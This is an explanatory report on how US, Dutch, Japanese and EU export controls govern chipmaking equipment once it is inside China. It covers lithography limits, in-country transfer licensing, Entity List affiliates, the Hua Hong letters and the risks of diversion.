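# Controlling the movement of chipmaking equipment inside China: transfer licences, vendor staff, import certificates and diversion

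## Chipmaking machines and why their location matters

Export controls on chipmaking equipment are laws that require companies to get government permission before sending certain machines to certain countries or buyers. The United States, the Netherlands and Japan, where the largest makers of these machines are based, all apply such controls to China. The controls apply mainly when a machine crosses a border. After that, the machine works for years, often decades, during which its Chinese owner can sell it, move it to another factory or use it to make a different kind of chip.

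### What a fab does

A fab, short for fabrication plant, makes chips on thin discs of silicon called wafers. It builds each chip in layers, using machines that lay down a film of material, print a pattern on it with light, remove the material the pattern leaves bare, check the result, and repeat the process for the next layer. The US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), which investigates competition with the party, reported in October 2025 that making a single chip takes over a hundred different pieces of equipment. Most of this equipment belongs to a few families.

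| Machine type | What it does | Main makers |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography | Projects the circuit pattern onto a light-sensitive coating | ASML; Nikon and Canon for older generations |
| Coating and developing | Spreads that coating and washes part of it away after exposure | Tokyo Electron |
| Deposition | Adds a thin film of material | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron |
| Etching | Removes material where the pattern leaves it bare | Lam Research, Tokyo Electron, Applied Materials |
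| Inspection and measurement | Finds defects and checks that layers line up | KLA, Applied Materials |

Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA are American, ASML is Dutch and Tokyo Electron is Japanese. Together these five toolmakers hold an estimated 80–85% of the world market, and ASML alone has about 83% of the lithography market.

Engineers rank manufacturing processes by "node", a label in nanometres (nm, billionths of a metre) that gets smaller as transistors shrink. Regulators use the label too, though it is only a rough guide to any real dimension. US controls target advanced nodes. In October 2025, the House Select Committee on the CCP gave the thresholds as 16/14 nm and below for logic chips, which do the computing; roughly 18 nm and below for DRAM, a computer's working memory; and 128 layers or more for NAND, the flash memory that keeps data when the power is off. Most of the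 chips in cars, factory equipment and many weapons are still made at older nodes.

### One scanner, two processes

The lithography machine, or scanner, has the most influence on how fine a chip's features can be. DUV immersion scanners print with deep ultraviolet light at a wavelength of 193 nm, through a film of water that sharpens the image. EUV scanners, the newer generation, use a far shorter wavelength, and the Netherlands has kept them out of the Chinese market. According to Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined*, immersion machines still print most layers on every advanced chip, and ASML shipped 131 of them in 2025, compared with 48 EUV machines.

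Why one immersion scanner can serve both an old process and a restricted one comes down to a formula, the Rayleigh criterion:

CD = k1 × λ / NA

Here CD is the smallest feature that one exposure can print, and λ is the wavelength of the light. NA, the numerical aperture, measures how much light the lens collects. The factor k1 covers everything else about the process and cannot go below 0.25. An immersion scanner has an NA of 1.35, so the smallest feature it can print in one exposure is about 36 nm. The smallest pitch, which is the distance from the start of one line to the start of the next in a repeating pattern, is about 71 nm. A 28 nm process stays above these limits, but the 7 nm process of TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, has a minimum pitch of 40 nm, which is too small for a single exposure.

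Fabs get past the floor by patterning repeatedly. In self-aligned quadruple patterning, the scanner prints lines at four times the pitch the fab wants. A deposition machine coats the sides of each line, and an etching machine removes the line and leaves the two side walls, which doubles the number of lines. A second round doubles it again. In *The Gaps In The New China Lithography Restrictions*, published in early 2023, SemiAnalysis calculated that immersion scanners could reach the 28 nm pitch of TSMC's 5 nm process this way at a k1 of 0.391, well above the limit. The scanner would print nothing finer than 56 nm, which is easy for it, and deposition and etching would produce the finer pattern. SemiAnalysis also calculated that even dry scanners, which lack the water film, could reach the 40 nm pitch of a 7 nm process, at higher cost.

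Repeated patterning adds steps, requires tighter alignment and produces more defective chips. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC has still reached 7 nm with it, but the House Select Committee on the CCP thought Chinese fabs were probably producing at that node with significantly reduced efficiency and yield (the share of chips that work).

The argument centres on ASML's NXT:1980i, which is useful for a 28 nm fab and can help with 7 nm. In late 2023 the Dutch government restricted exports to China of three better models, the NXT:2000i, 2050i and 2100i. The US government required a licence for the 1980i only if it was going to one of a select group of advanced fabs, such as SMIC South with its 7 nm lines, so the same machine could go to other Chinese fabs without one. Chinese orders for the 1980i nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024, purportedly for older processes.

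Much other equipment is in the same position. The House Select Committee on the CCP calls machines that any fab needs, whatever the generation of its chips, "node-agnostic". As of October 2025, US country-wide controls covered over three dozen types of equipment specific to advanced production, while node-agnostic machines were restricted only if bound for particular fabs and companies.

Governments care about the difference because advanced chips run AI systems and, increasingly, weapons. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *Selling the Forges of the Future* (2025) also cites concerns about surveillance, economic leverage and a Chinese industry that later sanctions could not reach. In 2025, US companies expected to produce over 14 million AI chips for use in the United States, while the US government assessed that Huawei was making no more than 200,000 of its Ascend AI chips (one outside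 analysis put the figure at 800,000). Huawei, the telecoms and electronics group, designs the Ascend chips and, by the committee's account, directs a clandestine network of fabs. SMIC is China's largest foundry (a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs) and its most advanced producer of logic chips. CXMT is China's leading DRAM maker and plans to expand into the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. YMTC is the country's leading NAND maker. Hua Hong is another large foundry group, known mainly for older processes. Tom's Hardware lists all five companies as targets of the MATCH Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in April 2026.

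### Export, transfer and diversion

The basic terms come from the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the US rules for civilian goods with military uses, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers. An export is a shipment from the United States to another country. A re-export is a shipment from one foreign country to another, such as from a warehouse in Malaysia to a fab in China. The EAR apply to a re-export if the item falls under US jurisdiction because of its origin, its US content or the US technology used to make it. An in-country transfer is a change in an item's end user or end use within the same foreign country. The end user is whoever finally operates the machine, and the end use is what they make with it.

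A licence is a government's permission for a particular transaction, often with conditions, so a company that needs one may still be able to sell. Between January 2021 and December 2024, one toolmaker applied for 196 licences to supply SMIC or its restricted affiliates. SMIC was already on the Entity List, which names organisations that may not receive items under the EAR without a licence. The House Select Committee on the CCP found that BIS approved 110 of the applications and denied 22; the other 64 were still pending or had been returned to the applicant without a decision. The approvals very likely did not cover equipment for advanced nodes.

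Diversion means passing an item to a user or use other than the one declared or licensed. Many transfers are not diversion, because an owner can lawfully pass a machine on if they hold a licence or the transaction does not need one.

Suppose a Chinese company buys an NXT:1980i scanner for a fab that makes 28 nm chips for cars, and declares that use in its paperwork. Two years later it sells the scanner to a company with a 7 nm line. The resale changes both the end user and the end use, and it leaves evidence such as a contract, a payment and a shipment. The first company could instead move the scanner to a second fab of its own and make 7 nm chips there. The end use would change, but the end user would not, and there would be no sale to record. Or the company could leave the scanner where it is, load new masks (the plates that carry the circuit pattern), rewrite the process recipe and start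 running 7 nm wafers. All three are in-country transfers, because the definition depends on who uses the machine and for what.

A machine can also move without being transferred. If the company trucks the scanner across the city to another of its own 28 nm lines, no transfer has taken place under the definition. A licence condition that ties the machine to an address could still forbid the move.

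How often Chinese companies do any of this is harder to establish. The House Select Committee on the CCP wrote that they "could be diverting" NXT:1980i scanners to advanced production, but this is a suspicion, not a documented case. SemiAnalysis estimated in early 2023 that SMIC already had over a hundred DUV machines and that, by reassigning them, it could process well over 100,000 wafers a month at 7 nm without importing another scanner. It added that Western governments did not know which processes the existing machines were used for. The capacity estimate is best read as a ceiling. The committee saw only limited growth in China's advanced logic capacity up to October 2025, so SMIC does not seem to have attempted a conversion on anything like that scale. It may have lacked other equipment, had poor yields or been earning good money from its older lines.

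### How many machines, and how much money

Chinese customers paid the five toolmakers $38 billion for equipment and services in 2024, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP. That was 39% of the five companies' combined revenue and 66% more than in 2022, when the United States introduced its first China-wide equipment controls. The Taipei Times said the purchases were made "without breaking the law". The committee does not claim that any toolmaker violated US, Dutch or Japanese law, but it did not look for illegal activity.

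China accounted for 44% of 2024 revenue at Tokyo Electron, 42% at Lam Research, 41% at KLA, and 36% at both ASML and Applied Materials, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's press release *New Investigation Reveals U.S. and Allied Companies Boosted the CCP's Semiconductor Industry* (2025). The companies' financial years do not line up exactly, so "2024" is approximate. State-owned enterprises accounted for 69% of the five companies' Chinese revenue. China's share of ASML's sales was larger by number of machines than by revenue because it was buying the cheaper models. It bought 59% of the 418 lithography systems that ASML sold worldwide in 2024, or about 250 machines, and 70% of the immersion systems.

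By 2026 China's share of equipment makers' sales had fallen much more than the value of those sales. In ASML's *Q3 FY2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), from 14 October, finance chief Roger Dassen forecast sales of €44–45 billion for the year, with China at around 20%, or about €9 billion. In 2024 China accounted for 36% of total sales of about €28 billion, a total derived from the growth figures in ASML's 2025 annual report, or about €10 billion. China's share therefore fell by nearly half, while the value of sales there fell by perhaps an eighth. At Applied Materials, the value barely changed. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Applied Materials Q3 2026* (2026) reports that China provided 28% of revenue in the quarter to late July, down from 35% a year earlier. But Applied Materials (2026) reported that total revenue grew 25% over the year to $9.12 billion, so sales to China were roughly $2.6 billion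 in both quarters.

Lam Research earned $2.89 billion in revenue from China in the quarter to 27 September 2026. That was 35% of its total revenue, up from 26% in the previous quarter but down from 43% a year before, according to EconoTimes' *Lam Says U.S. Export Rules Limit China Revenue* (2026). Lam says that US licence requirements have reduced its Chinese business, but much of the fall in China's shares reflects rapid growth elsewhere. Worldwide equipment billings rose 45% from a year earlier to a record $48.84 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to industry association figures in EconoTimes' *Global Semiconductor Equipment Billings Rise 45% to Record $48.84 Billion* (2026). ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, told investors in October that continued fab construction should support Chinese demand in 2027 and beyond (Zhang, 2026, *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales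 to China counterproductive*).

Counts of the machines already in place are scarcer than sales figures. ASML had installed 1,400 lithography and metrology machines in China by November 2023, according to TMTPost's *ASML Has Installed 1,400 Lithography and Metrology Machines in China* (2023), and the next year's sales would have added some 250 lithography systems. Chinese toolmakers supplied about 35% of the equipment installed in Chinese fabs in 2025, up from about 25% a year earlier, reports Wang (2026) in *Chinese chip tools reach 35% of equipment installed at local fabs*. Their share of Chinese companies' spending on new equipment was only about 23%, according to a Korean newspaper article by 이 (2026), *中 반도체 공장, 장비 3대 중 1대 '메이드 인 차이나'*. Foreign suppliers therefore still provided most of the equipment by either measure.

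Fabs depend on toolmakers to maintain and repair these machines, so the makers stay in contact with them after delivery. Export controls, however, were written mainly for the period up to delivery. Once a machine is in China, who must get permission to transfer it, and who would notice a transfer made without permission?

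## When US law requires a licence for a transfer inside China

Under US law, the party making the transfer needs the licence, and inside China that is usually the machine's Chinese owner. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives BIS authority over exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, as BIS noted in *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). BIS has not used that authority to require a licence for every transfer. A transfer can need one because of the kind of machine, its new use, the recipient, or a letter that BIS has sent about that recipient.

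### The machine and its list category

BIS's *Part 734* starts with whether the EAR apply to the item. They apply to American-made goods "wherever located", according to the University of Texas at Arlington (UTA) copy of the rules. An American-made etching machine that left California in 2021 is therefore still under US jurisdiction in 2026, even if it has had three Chinese owners who never dealt with an American company. Some foreign-made machines also come under the EAR, though BIS exempts much of what Dutch and Japanese companies ship.

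Jurisdiction alone does not create a licence requirement. Some requirements come from the Commerce Control List, which sorts goods by technical characteristics. Its codes for chipmaking and chip-testing equipment start with 3B.

| List category | Equipment | Does the category alone make a licence necessary for a transfer inside China? |
|---|---|---|
| Parts of 3B001 and 3B002 | The types most useful for advanced production, including certain etching, deposition, lithography and inspection machines | Yes, whoever the recipient is |
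| 3B993 and 3B994 | Further types that BIS added in December 2024 | Only if the recipient's Entity List entry carries "Footnote 5" |
| 3B991 and 3B992 | General chipmaking and test equipment | No |

The June 2026 text of eCFR's *§ 742.6 Regional stability* requires a licence for exports, re-exports and in-country transfers of 3B001 and 3B002 equipment "to or within" China. Section 742.4 contains a parallel requirement on national security grounds. The words "or within" mean the rule also covers equipment already in China, so an owner needs a licence even to sell a machine to a neighbouring fab that makes chips for washing machines.

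BIS created the 3B993 and 3B994 categories, along with Footnote 5, in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). The controls on these two categories are much narrower. A mature-node fab can sell a 3B993 machine to an unlisted company without the category itself triggering a licence requirement, and much of the equipment in an older fab is even less sensitive.

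### Advanced production and toolmaking

A machine outside the strictest categories can still need a licence because of what its user will do with it. BIS calls this a "catch-all" control. The main one for chipmaking is *§ 744.23 "Supercomputer," "advanced-node integrated circuits," and semiconductor manufacturing equipment*. Its wording dates from February 2025. BIS's November 2026 changes to neighbouring rules concerned advanced chips and data centres.

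Section 744.23 requires a licence from anyone who knows that an item will be used to make chips at a facility in China where advanced-node production occurs. This covers any item subject to the EAR, including vacuum pumps and spare seals as well as complete machines. BIS's August 2026 definition of an advanced-node chip includes any logic chip with non-planar transistors (ones built upwards from the surface of the wafer), whatever its node. A DRAM chip is advanced if its memory cell is smaller than 0.0026 square micrometres, if it stores more than 0.20 gigabits per square millimetre, or if it has more than 3,000 through-silicon vias, the vertical connections that join stacked memory chips.

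Sellers often do not know what a buyer's fab produces. When they do not, they still need a licence for equipment, materials, software or technology in Category 3 of the control list, which includes everything with a 3B code. A seller with good evidence that the buyer makes only 40 nm chips may not need one. The rule is sensible because sellers could otherwise avoid the licence requirement by not asking what the buyer makes.

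Section 744.23 also requires a licence for any item on the control list that will be used to develop or produce chipmaking equipment in China. If a fab sold its American etching machine to a Chinese toolmaker that wanted to take it apart and build a competing machine, the fab would need a licence, even if the machine were classified under 3B991. The rule extends to indirect supply, such as a part that goes into a component a Chinese company is developing for such equipment.

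BIS presumes that it will deny applications from Chinese companies. One exception is when a foreign-made item does the same job and does not need a licence under the section. BIS then decides case by case, which gives American sellers some protection against losing business to an unrestricted competitor. No licence exception (a standing permission for a defined class of transactions) can override the rule on advanced production.

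### Foreign-owned fabs

Suppliers must apply for a licence whoever owns the fab, but ownership affects how likely BIS is to grant it. BIS presumes approval for end users headquartered in the United States or in two groups of friendly countries and territories, as long as no Chinese company holds a majority. South Korea and Taiwan are in those groups. Samsung makes NAND in Xi'an, SK Hynix makes DRAM in Wuxi and NAND in Dalian, and TSMC makes logic chips in Nanjing. All three have advanced production in China, so American suppliers need authorisation to equip and maintain those fabs.

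The fabs previously had validated end-user status. BIS had approved the companies and their sites in advance, so suppliers could ship eligible items to them without applying for a licence each time. In 2025 BIS revoked the status with effect from 31 December. It said it intended to license former holders to run their existing fabs, but not to expand capacity or upgrade the technology. Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC then received annual licences for 2026.

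Under the old system, BIS had to revoke a status that otherwise continued indefinitely to cut off a fab. Under the new one, the companies need fresh permission for 2027, and BIS can decline to renew or renew on narrower terms, so they have less certainty when planning a production line that will run for ten years. The annual licence does not settle whether the companies can sell surplus machines. If Samsung wanted to sell an old etching machine from Xi'an to CXMT, the sale would be a new transfer to a new end user, and Samsung would have to follow the same rules as a Chinese seller.

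### Listed companies and their affiliates

The Entity List operates through section 744.11. Each entry states which items need a licence and how BIS will review applications. SMIC has been on the list since December 2020, and its licence requirement covers every item subject to the EAR, even an old machine or one that SMIC wants for a 90 nm line.

BIS's *§ 740.26 License Exception Restricted Fabrication "Facility" (RFF)* allows exports and transfers of less sensitive items to eligible listed fabs without an individual licence. It excludes the 3B001, 3B002, 3B993 and 3B994 categories and does not override the end-use rules. A general 3B991 machine could in principle go to one of these fabs, but only if the fab was not making advanced chips.

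Transfers of 3B993 and 3B994 equipment to companies marked Footnote 5 on the Entity List need a licence because of that designation, and a special foreign direct product rule extends US jurisdiction to much of the foreign-made equipment they might buy. Companies had until 31 December 2024 to comply for certain items, according to *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*, a summary by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs. Section 744.23 exempts transfers to Footnote 5 companies from its rules on advanced production, but this makes little practical difference because the Entity List already requires a licence for those transfers.

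One weakness of listing companies by name is that, as of December 2026, an unlisted company is not subject to the list's restrictions merely because a listed company owns it. BIS tried to change this on 30 September 2025 with its affiliates rule. Any company in which listed companies together held at least 50%, such as two with 25% each, would have come under the same restrictions as its owners. The rule would have covered many subsidiaries without BIS having to find and name them.

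The affiliates rule was in force for about six weeks before BIS suspended it for a year in November 2025. Shortly before the year ran out, BIS extended the suspension to 10 January 2027. On 9 November 2026 China announced that it would suspend its own export controls on 16 American entities for another two months. The Chinese commerce ministry linked that decision to the latest round of trade talks between the two countries, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). The matching periods suggest that the two governments are now bargaining over the affiliates rule. Whether it returns in January probably depends more on the trade talks than on how much diversion it would prevent.

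During the suspension, a fab that sells a machine to an unlisted SMIC subsidiary needs a licence only if the machine's category, the subsidiary's production or a BIS letter requires one. But if a listed parent is the purchaser or end user, the Entity List requirement applies even if the contract names only the subsidiary.

### The Hua Hong letters

Under section 744.23, BIS can create a licence requirement by telling a company or individual that they need a licence to supply a particular end user because of an "unacceptable risk" of advanced production or another restricted use. Only the Deputy Assistant Secretary for Export Administration can give this notice or direct someone else to give it. If the notice is oral, a written version must follow within two working days. These "is-informed" letters let BIS act without spending months drafting a regulation.

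In April 2026 BIS sent such letters to at least a few equipment companies, believed to include Lam Research, Applied Materials and KLA. The letters ordered them to halt certain shipments to two Hua Hong facilities, according to *US orders chip equipment companies to halt some shipments*, a Reuters report in The Standard based on unnamed sources. One was Fab 6 in Shanghai, a 28/22 nm plant according to the website of Huali, Hua Hong's contract chipmaking business. Reuters had reported in March that Huali was preparing a 7 nm process there and planned to make a few thousand wafers a month by the end of the year. The other facility, known as 8a, was believed to be under construction. The letters were also meant to stop shipments to Huali itself. Neither Hua Hong nor Huali was under US trade sanctions at the time, as *Commerce Department Seeks To Undercut Chinese AI Sector by Targeting Chipmakers*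 (2026) pointed out. Its publisher, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), is a Washington research institute that favours tighter controls.

The general rule already required a licence for supplies to any facility that the seller knew to be making advanced chips. The letters gave certainty to the companies that received them. Section 744.23 refers to facilities where advanced production "occurs", so a lawyer could argue that it does not cover a plant that is still developing its process, or a building with no production at all. A toolmaker that has received a letter cannot rely on that argument. This matters because a fab buys most of its equipment before it makes its first advanced wafer.

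The letters bind only their recipients. If a third Chinese fab wanted to sell its Lam etching machine to Fab 6, a letter to Lam would place no obligation on that fab, which would have to check the general rule. Under the regulation, the absence of a letter does not excuse anyone from that rule. The publicity may have helped here, because after the Reuters reports a seller could hardly claim to know that Fab 6 made only mature chips, and a seller who does not know needs a licence for any 3B machine.

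Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the letters "overdue and welcome" in The Standard, but argued that they would have no effect unless they also covered shipments from the toolmakers' overseas subsidiaries. Section 744.23 covers only items subject to the EAR, so a machine built abroad with little US content may fall outside it. Hua Hong may also be able to buy replacements from foreign or Chinese suppliers. BIS requires companies to stop shipments already in transit when they receive certain kinds of notice, but notices under section 744.23 are not among them. A letter that relied on this section would therefore need its own instructions for goods in transit.

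In 2022 BIS sent similar letters to chip designers and toolmakers, and the restrictions later became rules that applied to more companies. Reuters reported that under the Trump administration BIS has used letters fairly often but has not always turned them into regulations. A letter is a reasonable stopgap when a fab is about to be equipped. It is worse than a rule as a permanent arrangement because competitors without a letter can keep selling, and a Chinese owner will not find the restriction in the published regulations.

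### Knowledge, licence terms and later violations

Under the EAR, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability that something is true or will happen. BIS can infer that awareness when a person consciously disregards known facts or wilfully avoids learning the facts. Some rules apply regardless of knowledge, so a seller who transfers a 3B001 machine or supplies a listed company without a licence commits a violation even by honest mistake, although BIS may be lenient about the penalty.

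The licence requirement in section 744.23 depends on knowledge "at the time of" the transfer. If a fab sells a general machine in 2024 with good reason to believe that the buyer makes only 40 nm chips, the fab does not become liable when the buyer switches to 14 nm two years later. Any duty to get a licence for that switch falls on the buyer.

A licence covers only the items, parties and end uses described in the application, so permission to supply one fab does not extend to the machine's next owner or to a more advanced process at the same fab. BIS can add conditions, such as a ban on resale or a duty to report the machine's location. The least sensitive machines, which can leave the United States without a licence, carry no such conditions. Their owners need to consider only the general rules and any promises made to the supplier, and BIS has less information about these machines than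 about licensed ones.

General Prohibition Ten, in section 736.2(b)(10), also restricts people who had no part in a violation. Nobody may buy, sell, finance, transport, store, use or service an item subject to the EAR if they know that a violation has occurred, or is about to occur, in connection with it. If a fab sold an etching machine to SMIC without the necessary licence, a haulier who knew this could not lawfully move the machine. With the same knowledge, a bank could not fund the purchase and Lam could not repair the machine afterwards. The prohibition would still apply if the machine were resold, although a company can ask BIS for permission to keep dealing with it.

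BIS reads this prohibition broadly. In October 2024 it warned banks that they could breach it by financing a transaction. In May 2025 it warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips could also be a breach, because their production had probably involved a violation of US rules. For chipmaking equipment, the prohibition is most useful against companies that fabs need repeatedly and that have business in the United States, above all the toolmakers. It applies only if there has been a violation, so a lawful sale between two mature-node fabs does not trigger it. The haulier, bank or engineer must also know about the violation, which gives everyone in the chain a reason not to ask about the machine's history, even though deliberately avoiding the facts can count as knowledge. Separate limits on US persons can stop an American engineer from helping an advanced fab, even with machines BIS does not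 otherwise control.

### One etching machine, three outcomes

Suppose a Chinese mature-node fab with no history of problems bought an American etching machine in 2021, when the purchase needed no licence. BIS introduced its chipmaking end-use rule in October 2022 and revised the equipment controls in *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), which took effect that November. These rules did not make the 2021 purchase unlawful, but they apply to any transfer the owner makes now. The licence requirement depends partly on whether the machine's technical characteristics put it in the general category or in 3B001.c, which covers certain etching equipment. The table assumes that BIS has not sent the owner a letter.

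| Event in December 2026 | General machine (3B991) | Sensitive machine (3B001.c) |
|---|---|---|
| The owner sells it to another mature-node fab | No licence if the owner knows that the buyer makes no advanced chips in that building; otherwise the owner needs one under section 744.23(a)(2)(ii) | The owner needs a licence under sections 742.4 and 742.6 |
| The owner sells it to SMIC | The owner needs a licence under section 744.11 | The owner needs a licence under sections 744.11, 742.4 and 742.6 |
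| The owner keeps it and uses it for advanced production | The owner needs a licence under section 744.23(a)(2)(i) | The owner needs a licence under sections 744.23(a)(2)(i), 742.4 and 742.6 |

The sale to SMIC is the easiest case because SMIC is on a public list and the licence requirement covers every item, whatever the seller believes about SMIC's process. If more than one section applies, BIS reviews the application under the policies of each.

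An owner selling a general machine to another mature-node fab should be able to show why it believes the buyer makes no advanced chips. It does not have to apply for a licence, so it need not send that evidence to BIS, and BIS may never learn of the sale. The same owner would need a licence to sell to a chip research centre if it could not establish which processes the centre used.

The third case is legally the most uncertain. On a plain reading of BIS's *§ 734.16 Transfer (in-country)*, which dates from 2016, the change of use is a transfer, and the fab needs a licence before it uses the machine on 14 nm wafers. But older BIS guidance described an in-country transfer as a shipment or release "from one person to another person", which does not fit an owner who keeps its machine. Section 744.23 concerns items that are "destined" for a use or a place, a word that fits poorly with a machine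 that has stayed in the same place for five years. The EAR also define end use only as a detailed description of how the recipient intends to use the goods. If the 2021 paperwork listed the use as "production of integrated circuits", the owner's lawyers could argue that the end use has not changed.

BIS left less room for such arguments when it dealt with a similar problem in AI chips. Under BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a data centre may need a licence if it starts to supply significant computing power to Chinese companies after it has received its chips. The duty falls on the owner, the operator or whoever else makes the transfer. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reads the rule as applying even to someone who had no part in the original sale. This supports the view that BIS regards a change of use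 by the same owner as a transfer. The plain reading is probably right, but BIS has not written an equally explicit provision for chipmaking machines, and an owner could use that omission to contest the reading.

If the fab starts an advanced line but leaves the etching machine on its old 28 nm work in the same building, the machine has the same user and the same use as before, so there is probably no transfer and no need for a licence. However, a supplier would need a licence to send a new spare part for the machine if it knew the part was going to a building where advanced production occurs.

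### Buildings, lawful resales and Chinese sellers

The EAR define a facility as a building or outdoor area in which people use an item for a particular purpose. BIS told exporters, in guidance reproduced by the National Law Review, that a chip fabrication facility is "a building where the production at the restricted technology level occurs". If a company runs an advanced line in one building and an older line next door, a supplier who knows this can therefore equip the older building without a licence, provided that the company is unlisted and the machines are outside the strictest categories.

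Drawing the line this way makes sense, since a company-wide rule would stop lawful supplies to all of a large chipmaker's plants because of one. But the rule is hard to enforce after delivery. If the company moves a general machine next door and uses it to make advanced chips, it needs a licence, but no sale or customs form reveals the change. The company could also leave the machine in place and bring advanced wafers to it for etching. This should not avoid the licence requirement, because section 744.23 exempts only back-end steps such as packaging and testing, so the older building would itself become a place of advanced production. But a supplier who visited only occasionally might see only ordinary wafers there.

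The same problem can extend over several sales between unlisted companies. A general machine can pass lawfully from one mature-node fab to another, and then to a third, without anyone applying for a licence. A licence is required only when someone transfers the machine to a restricted user or use. Whoever makes that transfer must apply, and the earlier owners have broken no rule unless they knew where the machine was going. By then the toolmaker's sales records may be three owners out of date. Requiring a licence for every in-country transfer would make each sale visible, at least on paper, but it would also bring a great deal of ordinary second-hand trade into the US licensing system.

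It is also hard to make a Chinese seller comply. BIS estimates that a licence application takes 29.7 minutes, but a seller who wants to supply an advanced Chinese fab can expect a refusal, so applying mainly alerts BIS to the plan. Under the Export Control Reform Act, a wilful violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. Civil fines can reach twice the value of the transaction. These penalties do little to deter a company with no American assets and no staff who travel to countries that might extradite them.

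BIS has more influence over a company that needs American goods. It can put the seller on the Entity List or bar it from receiving items under the EAR, which would seriously hurt a working fab that depends on US parts and service. Foreign groups with business outside China are also exposed. BIS penalised one of them, the engineering company Exyte, over transfers inside China. A small dealer in used equipment has much less to lose. It can buy a machine from a closing fab, resell it and dissolve the company before US officials know the machine has moved.

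## What Dutch, Japanese and EU rules can do after a machine is delivered

Dutch and EU law require a licence to export a chipmaking machine from the European Union, but not for one Chinese company to sell it to another later. Japanese law also licenses only the shipment out of Japan, though Japan asks the buyer to sign promises that cover later sales. This gap matters most for lithography, because most immersion scanners in China come from ASML and the US government has exempted many of them from its own rules.

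### What EU law counts as an export

The EU Dual-Use Regulation of 2021 covers goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. Its text, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2016)616*, defines an export as taking goods out of the EU's customs territory, or sending software or technology out of it by email, telephone or other electronic means. The regulation also uses the terms "re-export" and "transfer", but more narrowly than US law does. Re-export means taking foreign goods that had entered the EU out again, and transfer means moving items from one member state to another, so neither term covers moving a scanner from a fab in Wuxi to one in Shanghai.

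The regulation also covers brokers, but only when they arrange sales from one non-EU country to another. A Dutch dealer could need authorisation to arrange the sale of a used scanner from China to another non-EU country if the machine was meant for a weapons programme, but would not need it for a sale within China, such as from Wuxi to Shanghai.

The EU rules on technical assistance apply more directly to a machine that is already in China. They cover repair, maintenance, testing and training, whether the engineer travels to the fab or helps by telephone. But a company needs authorisation only if it knows, or its government has told it, that the equipment is meant for weapons of mass destruction or certain military purposes, which do not include making 7 nm chips. The regulation also exempts the minimum work needed to install, operate, maintain or repair an item that had an export licence.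 Member states can add controls for goods outside the EU list, but the EU regulation alone would rarely stop an engineer from visiting a scanner that had passed to a new owner.

Governments can do more when they grant the export licence. They must consider the risk of diversion, and an individual licence normally requires a statement of end use. They can also revoke a licence later, but this only stops machines that have not yet shipped. A licence also normally lasts no more than two years, while a scanner can work for decades. The exporter holds the licence, so if a Chinese buyer violates its end-use statement, the Dutch government can act on ASML's licences but has no case against the buyer under the regulation.

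### The Dutch steps, model by model

The Netherlands stopped granting licences for EUV exports to China in 2019, according to a 2023 analysis of the US agreement with the Dutch and Japanese governments by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute. Immersion scanners were harder to control because the Wassenaar Arrangement, the main international forum for export controls, had not put them on its list, and Russia, a member, could veto any addition.

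The Dutch government instead used an EU provision that lets a member state control extra goods for reasons of public security. The *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023), published in the Staatscourant, the Dutch government gazette, prohibits exporting listed chipmaking equipment "uit Nederland" (from the Netherlands) without a licence. It also covers specially designed parts, and the software and technology for the equipment. Applicants must name the end user, and customs can ask for the sales contract and a declaration of end use.

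The regulation identifies scanners by performance. The first test uses the Rayleigh formula with k1 fixed at 0.25, which must give a result of 45 nm or less. Immersion scanners meet this test, at about 36 nm. Dry scanners fail it because their numerical aperture cannot exceed 1, so their result is never below about 48 nm. The second test is overlay, which is how accurately the machine places a new pattern over an earlier one. The initial overlay limit of 1.50 nm covered the NXT:2000i and later models but not the 1970i or 1980i.

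| Date | Dutch step | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 September 2023 | First chip-equipment regulation | Licences for the NXT:2000i and later immersion scanners, and for some deposition equipment |
| Around the end of 2023 | Partial revocation of an export licence | Some Chinese customers lose access to the NXT:2050i and 2100i |
| 7 September 2024 | Overlay limit raised to 2.40 nm | Licences for the NXT:1970i and 1980i |
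| 1 April 2025 | Further extension | Licences for some inspection and measurement equipment, lithography software and scanner upgrades |
| 15 November 2025 | Part of the Dutch list moves to the EU list | The EU controls the most accurate immersion scanners; the 1970i and 1980i stay under the Dutch rule |

ASML disclosed the revocation in its *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024) and said it affected a small number of customers. The revocation came only months after the licence requirement began, so the government was evidently willing to withdraw approval it had already given for sales.

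Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2024) explains that the older scanners were added because they too could help to make advanced chips with military uses. The ministry expected nine licence applications at first, then five a year. ASML was selling far more scanners of this class to China, so one licence presumably covers several machines.

The later change most relevant to installed machines is in Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2025), which requires a licence for any upgrade intended to raise a controlled scanner's output by at least 1%. A fab that bought a 1980i before September 2024 got the machine without a Dutch licence, but ASML now needs one to send it such an upgrade.

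The split in Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken van 20 november 2025* (2025) also leaves a gap within Europe. The Dutch rule on the 1980i applies to exports from the Netherlands, so it would not cover a used 1980i that a German fab sold and shipped to a Chinese buyer. Germany could require a licence under the Dual-Use Regulation based on the Dutch list, but only after its authorities had told the exporter that the intended use raised a security concern. The NXT:2000i and later models avoid this gap because they are on the EU list.

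### Case by case and country-neutral

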